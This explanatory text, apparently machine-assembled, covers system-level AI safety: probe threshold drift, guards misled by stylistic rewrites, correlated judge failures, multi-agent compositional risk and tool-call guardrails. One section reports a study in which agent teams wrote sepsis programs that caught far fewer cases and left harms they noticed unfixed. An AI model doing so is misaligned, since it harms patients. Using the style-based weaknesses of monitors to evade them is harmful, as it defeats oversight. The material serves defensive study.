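In the worst case (the first row), the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (Each multiplier is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts, so the one in this row is slightly higher than 15.12 / 1.01.) If the shop received 100,000 harmless messages a day, the number wrongly flagged would rise from about 1,000 to about 15,000, and the staff would soon notice.

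The last row is more worrying because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before and its false alarms almost disappeared, so customers' complaints would not reveal the problem. This happened in only one of the 18 comparisons, which is weak evidence about how common such failures are.

The two phases don't show which kinds of update are riskier, because they also used different prompt formats, which could explain the different failure counts. In the first phase, six of the seven updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the probes processed plain prompts. The second phase mostly covered later versions and training stages of chat models, and the prompts had the usual chat formatting. The second phase is closer to what the shop would do when it replaces one chat model with the next.

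### Why the threshold drifts, and how to reset it

Because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, an update that moves the activations of all prompts in a similar way adds roughly the same amount to every score. This moves the operating point but not AUROC, as in the earlier example of customers who write differently. An update can also spread the scores out or draw them together. Shire and Kim model both effects:

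new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. In the earlier example, a threshold of 2.33 flagged 1% of benign messages. If an update raised their mean score from 0 to 0.8, the probe would flag 6.3%. If it also raised the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the probe would flag 10.1%.

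This model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 second-phase tests, which covered several layers of each LLM. A version that included only the shift in the mean was that accurate in 46. In the 22 tests where the rate had changed noticeably, the full model reached this accuracy in 17 and the mean-only version in 9, so the change in spread matters too. The model uses benign scores from after the update, so it can explain the drift but cannot forecast it.

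Updates meant to make a model safer may cause the most drift. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF and, separately, on the harmless instructions in Alpaca. In the worst-affected layer, the probe's false-positive rate rose to 21 times its target after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and to 1.6 times after training on Alpaca. They suggest that safety training moves ordinary prompts towards what the probe treats as harmful. They trained only one model on each dataset, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

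The operator can correct the false-positive rate without new labels or retraining. They keep the benign prompts that set the original threshold, run them through the updated model, and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase comparisons.

Those averages cover many repetitions, and a single reset is less precise. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten lie above the new threshold, so the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic. If the shop set its threshold on questions about kettles and now mostly sells medicines, the reset will give the right rate for kettle questions but may not for medicine questions.

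Resetting the threshold does not restore the old recall. On the worst-affected Mistral probe, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The 79% in the table came from flagging far more prompts of every kind.

Duan proposed a different repair, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones. Judged by AUROC, it fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim applied two versions of it to their first-phase probes, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one version and in six of nine with the other. An operator who uses this repair should therefore still check the threshold.

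### Guarantees that survive a swap

A guard that reads only text has an advantage if it checks the customer's message before anything else happens, because its input is then the same whichever language model or retriever the shop uses, and so are its verdicts. Gravara and colleagues' claim holds for this guard, as it does for the fixed limit on refunds. For most other modules, swapping the language model or retriever changes the input.

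| Module | After a new language model | After a new retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on refunds | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Guard on the customer's message alone | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Guard on the message and retrieved pages | Unchanged | New text around the message |
| Guard on the reply | New replies | New replies |
| Probe on the customer's message alone | New activations for the same text | Unchanged |

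Replacing the main model can change an output guard's judgments, even though the guard doesn't use that model's activations, because the new model writes different replies. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style in *Know Thy Judge* by having a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. When the answers were rewritten to read like stories, the share of harmful ones missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful answers, but it wrongly flagged 18% of safe ones instead of 12%. Bullet points made all four guards slightly more accurate. Because only 50 of the answers were harmful, WildGuard's rise amounts to just five more misses, while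 the rise for HarmBench's classifier amounts to twelve.

A guard's performance can also depend on which model wrote the answers it checks. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that, in tests with jailbreak prompts, guards' F1 varied considerably with the answering model. It suggests that guards trained on one model's answers may transfer poorly to others'. She et al. found that the answering model also affected how often retrieved passages flipped a guard's judgment, but the effect differed between guards. Llama Guard 2 and 4 had their lowest flip rates on answers by Gemma 7B, while gpt-oss-20B had its highest on those answers.

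When the shop changes the retriever, it can limit rechecking by running the guard on a stored set of messages with the old and new pages and having people label only the messages on which its judgment flips. At the average rate for input checks, 2,000 messages would give about 220 flips. Those labels show whether the change made the guard better or worse, but not which errors it made both times. After a change of language model, an output guard still needs a fresh sample of labelled replies.

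## Whether safe components make a safe system

After changing its retriever and language model, the shop might retest each part of its assistant and conclude that the whole is safe. The argument would run as follows:

1. Each component passed its own test.
2. The system does nothing that its components do not do.
3. Therefore, the system is safe.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because passing a test shows only that a component works under the test's conditions. A guard may judge the same message differently when it is surrounded by retrieved pages, and a probe's threshold may no longer suit the model after an update. Even if every component works perfectly within the system, the conclusion does not follow, because several harmless actions can do harm together. The second premise is true in that some component carries out each of the system's actions, but the argument needs the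 stronger claim that a single component causes each harm.

### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a simple model of agents to prove that safe components can form an unsafe system. The model has a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each giving the capabilities that together produce another one. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach from that set by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

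The proof needs only three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *c*, and one rule, that *a* and *b* together produce *c*. Only *c* is forbidden. One agent has *a* and another has *b*:

cl({*a*}) = {*a*}

cl({*b*}) = {*b*}

cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *c*}

Each agent is safe alone because it has only one of the two capabilities the rule requires, but together they can reach *c*. In the shop, *a* might be the ability to change the bank account on a customer's record, and *b* the ability to pay refunds into that account. Two assistants with one ability each can together send a customer's refund to a stranger, which neither could do alone.

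The result depends on a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, any capability the two agents could reach together would follow from a single starting capability by a chain of rules, and the agent that started with it could reach the same capability alone.

The model also assumes that agents pool all their capabilities, never lose one, and operate under a complete list of rules. It counts a system as unsafe if it can reach a forbidden result, however unlikely that is. Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix the failure is too strong. If the refund tool blocked payments to any account changed in the past week, *a* and *b* would no longer produce *c* within a week of the change. But the tool's designer would have to know that another assistant can change accounts.

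The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show how often such cases arise. Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which agents used several tools. Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless, as in the paper's example of a travel agent that needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. The figure therefore shows that joint dependencies are common, but it does not measure how often they lead to forbidden results.

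*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests cases where harmless pieces of data reveal private information when combined. Each of several agents held a harmless table, such as customers' names or purchases, and a questioner could combine their answers to infer private facts about a named person's health. With two of the three models, agents that only reasoned before answering blocked 31% and 39% of the sensitive queries. When the agents shared their records of earlier questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90%. The questioner was hostile and had a correct plan from the start, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary use would leak private information.

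Guarantees for components can add up to a guarantee for the whole system. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent an obligation and certifies the system as safe only if the obligations together logically entail its safety goal. In the shop, one assistant could be required to record the date of every account change, and the other to refuse refunds to accounts changed in the past week. Together, these obligations entail that no refund goes to a recently changed account. Someone has to state that goal before testing the assistants, a step missing from the shop's original argument.

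### Stacked filters

People can make a similar mistake in arithmetic. A company that does not fully trust one filter might install three and block any message that at least one flags. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports it, arguing that no single safety technique is dependable enough. Suppose each filter misses 20% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones.

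| | If errors are independent | If all three err on the same messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages that all three miss | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 20% |
| Safe messages that at least one flags | 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% | 1% |

Out of 1,000 harmful messages, the stack would let through 8 in one case and 200 in the other. Testing each of the three filters separately would give the same results in both cases.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much real filters overlap. It used 560 agent actions that a safe system should block to test a layer of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

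| Stack | Missed by each layer | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Three judges from one company | 10.5%, 10.5%, 17.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges were worth 1.32 layers and the three judges 1.47, while the rules and one judge were worth 2.06. The small excess over 2 could easily be chance, since that pair jointly missed only seven actions.

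The rules match text patterns without using a language model, which may be why they seldom missed the same actions as a judge. The judges probably had difficulty with many of the same actions, and this shared difficulty explains 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on the method of calculation. Using a judge from another company gave no clear advantage. The five identically trained guards in the MOOD experiments also gave nearly the same scores.

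A layer's own accuracy did not reliably predict how much it added to the system. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats referral to a human as a miss. But these rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

These results come from a fixed set of actions that nobody tailored to the filters. Yang also found no dependence between the rules and the judges, but this does not show that they are independent. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it an open question whether the protective layers of agent systems fail independently enough to give real assurance.

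Stacking defences can also introduce new faults. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes four defences for an agent's memory, wrapped around one another. The wrapping stopped one component, which reorders search results, from reaching the stored memories, and it failed on every question. The fault caused a crash, so the researchers noticed and fixed it before their reported runs. A fault that returned no memories without raising an error could have been mistaken for a valid result.

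### Why correlation hurts filters but helps chains

Redundant filters fail only if all of them miss the same harm, while a chain of steps fails if any step goes wrong. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, shows that correlated errors affect the two in opposite ways. If two components fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and both fail together with probability *q*, then

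probability that both fail = *q*

probability that at least one fails = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *q*

Positive correlation between component failures raises *q*, the probability that both components fail, without changing their individual failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The probability that at least one fails therefore falls by the same amount. In Li's example, each component fails 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.298.

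| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail (two redundant filters) | 0.25% | 1.67% |
| At least one fails (a chain of two steps) | 9.75% | 8.33% |

The correlation makes the filters 6.7 times as likely to fail together, but cuts the chain's failure rate by about 15%. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment with filters, and use the average correlation that Li measured in a two-step system for detecting and classifying network attacks.

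In the shop's assistant, one confusing message might make the retriever, the model and the refund step all fail. The failures are then concentrated in fewer runs, as with a corrector's needless edits. False alarms from stacked filters follow the same pattern, because one flag is enough to block a message. In the earlier example, the false alarm rate therefore fell from 3% to 1% when the filters erred on the same messages.

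With three or more components, positive correlation between every pair is not enough for this result. Li's theorem requires a stronger condition called association, which means that any two quantities that never decrease as more components fail have a covariance of at least zero. In one of the paper's examples, each of three steps fails half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. The chain fails in 73% or 96% of runs, depending on how often all three steps fail together, compared with 87.5% under independence. Failure rates for single steps and pairs therefore do not determine the system's failure rate, so a team that wants to know that rate has to record which steps failed in each run.

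The correlation in Li's system was about the same whether the two steps used the same language model or different ones, probably because some inputs are hard for any model. Buying a second filter from another company may therefore not make the two filters' errors independent.

### Teams of agents that check less

Agents can also behave differently in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The agents had to write a program that uses patients' records to decide whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make the program catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the results show how the agents traded safety against cost.

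With all five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases on average. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. Neither a test of the model on its own nor the team's result on the other task would have predicted these differences.

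Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder had one module to write, so the team was less likely to run the finished program on real data. Agents that did notice missed cases were more likely to leave the problem alone if it lay outside their module. The researchers used a language model to record from the transcripts whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm or tried to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 after they adjusted for these three behaviours.

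That adjustment does not prove cause and effect, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Experiments that changed the team are stronger evidence. In one version, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis results back to the single agent's level, and on the news task only Opus 4.6 still had a gap of more than a few points. Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The safety lead may have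 worked better because it was responsible for the finished program and could fix it, while a reviewer could only request changes to a module.

### Training all the components together

Developers can also train components on the quality of the system's final output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, call their method SysDPO. In a system of two models, the first turns a request *x* into an intermediate text *y*, and the second uses both to write the final output *z*. The probability of a complete run is

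*p*(*y*, *z* | *x*) = *p*₁(*y* | *x*) × *p*₂(*z* | *x*, *y*)

People or a scoring program compare two final outputs for the same request. Training then minimises

*L* = −E[log σ(β log(*p*(*s*⁺ | *x*) / *p*_ref(*s*⁺ | *x*)) − β log(*p*(*s*⁻ | *x*) / *p*_ref(*s*⁻ | *x*)))]

where *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the runs with the better and worse outputs, *p*_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the system, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy. Lowering the loss makes the better run more likely relative to the worse one. The logarithm turns the product of the two models' probabilities into a sum, so training can adjust both models even though only plain text passes between them.

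Wang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, this produces a system whose output probabilities match the preferences. The components must form a graph without loops, the training data must be unlimited, every combination of intermediate and final outputs must have some chance of appearing in that data, and the reference system must treat all outputs as equally likely. Real training does not exactly meet any of the conditions on the data or the reference system, so the evidence that the method works in practice has to come from experiments.

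In one experiment, a language model wrote captions for an image generator, which had to produce three pictures showing a steady change, such as an increasingly angry cat. Training both models together raised the share of sequences in the right order from 32% to 73%. Training only the language model raised it to 65%, and training only the image generator raised it to 38%. In another experiment, two language models answered questions in sequence. A judge preferred the jointly trained pair to an untrained pair 66.4% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a separately trained pair. That test had only 193 questions, so the advantage over separate training is uncertain.

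These experiments measured coordination and answer quality, not safety. To use SysDPO for safety, a developer would need comparisons that penalise harmful results and access to the weights of every model SysDPO trains. Replacing one model might also require retraining the others, which would make separate modules much less convenient.

### Enforcing rules around the tools

A layer of rules between the models and their tools doesn't need access to the models' weights. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes one that can allow, deny or alter a tool call, or send it for approval. Because such a layer can take earlier calls into account, it could stop a system from changing a customer's bank account and then paying a refund into it.

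Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded sequences of tool calls with simulated tools and no language model. They turned 20% of the eligible calls into misuse, such as deleting files outside the permitted folder, and also simulated faults such as timeouts. They did 45 runs at each level of enforcement.

| Enforcement | Misuse blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, format checks, or lists of permitted tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
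| Limits on arguments, retries and cost as well | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Approvals and removal of secrets as well | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Nearly all the protection came from the limits on arguments, retries and cost. The last step reduced completed tasks from six to three, but neither this drop nor the rise in blocked misuse was statistically significant.

Falsely blocking 6.7% of harmless calls is a problem when a task needs many of them. If the errors were independent, a task with ten harmless calls would have at least one false block about half the time. The loss might be smaller with a capable agent, which could read the reason for a denial and try another way, as a replayed script generally cannot. The added faults and misuse also made the completion rate low before any enforcement, so the figures do not predict what the shop would lose.

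### Safety in context, and the value of component tests

Safety engineers who study industrial accidents treat safety as a property of a whole system in its context of use, including the people and organisations around it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They call safety emergent, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact, and point out that accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. They consider a model's good benchmark results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

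A component's safety record in one system may not carry over to another, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing cited a subsystem's record in a military tanker as evidence that the subsystem would be safe in the new airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots had not learned about, and fatal crashes followed. A shop that relies on a safety module's record in someone else's chatbot is using the same kind of evidence, though with far less at stake.

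Kroll and colleagues also criticise engineers who multiply the failure probabilities of components and then dismiss the risk because the result is tiny. The overlap between language-model judges supports this criticism. Kroll and colleagues recommend dedicated senior safety staff, a role similar to the safety lead that helped the teams of agents.

Their approach is harder to turn into a routine test. The shop cannot try every kind of customer, message and fault, so an end-to-end test also covers only a sample of the conditions the system will meet. If the system fails the test, the result alone does not show which part to repair.

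Component tests are better at locating faults, including some that the rest of the system hides. On 87 dangerous actions from areas such as cloud services and databases, Yang's rule layer missed 46 (52.9%). Paired with any one of the four judges, it missed only one to three. A test of the pair would have given an excellent result without showing that about half of the actions were caught only by the judge. An operator who switched to a weaker judge could lose much of the protection without knowing why.

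Component tests also take less work than tests of the whole system. A system with five components and three candidate versions of each needs 15 component tests, but has 243 possible combinations. Joint failures are rare, so observing them takes more labelled cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, a tester needs 14 harmful messages for a filter that misses 20% of them, but about 370 for a stack that misses 0.8%.

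When several filters read the same input, the shop can run every filter on every message in one labelled set and record each verdict separately. It can then calculate the miss rate of each filter and of the whole stack. This does not work for a chain, because an error in one step changes what the next step receives. For a chain, the shop has to run the complete assistant and log each step's input and output, starting with the combinations of components it plans to release and the tasks that move money.
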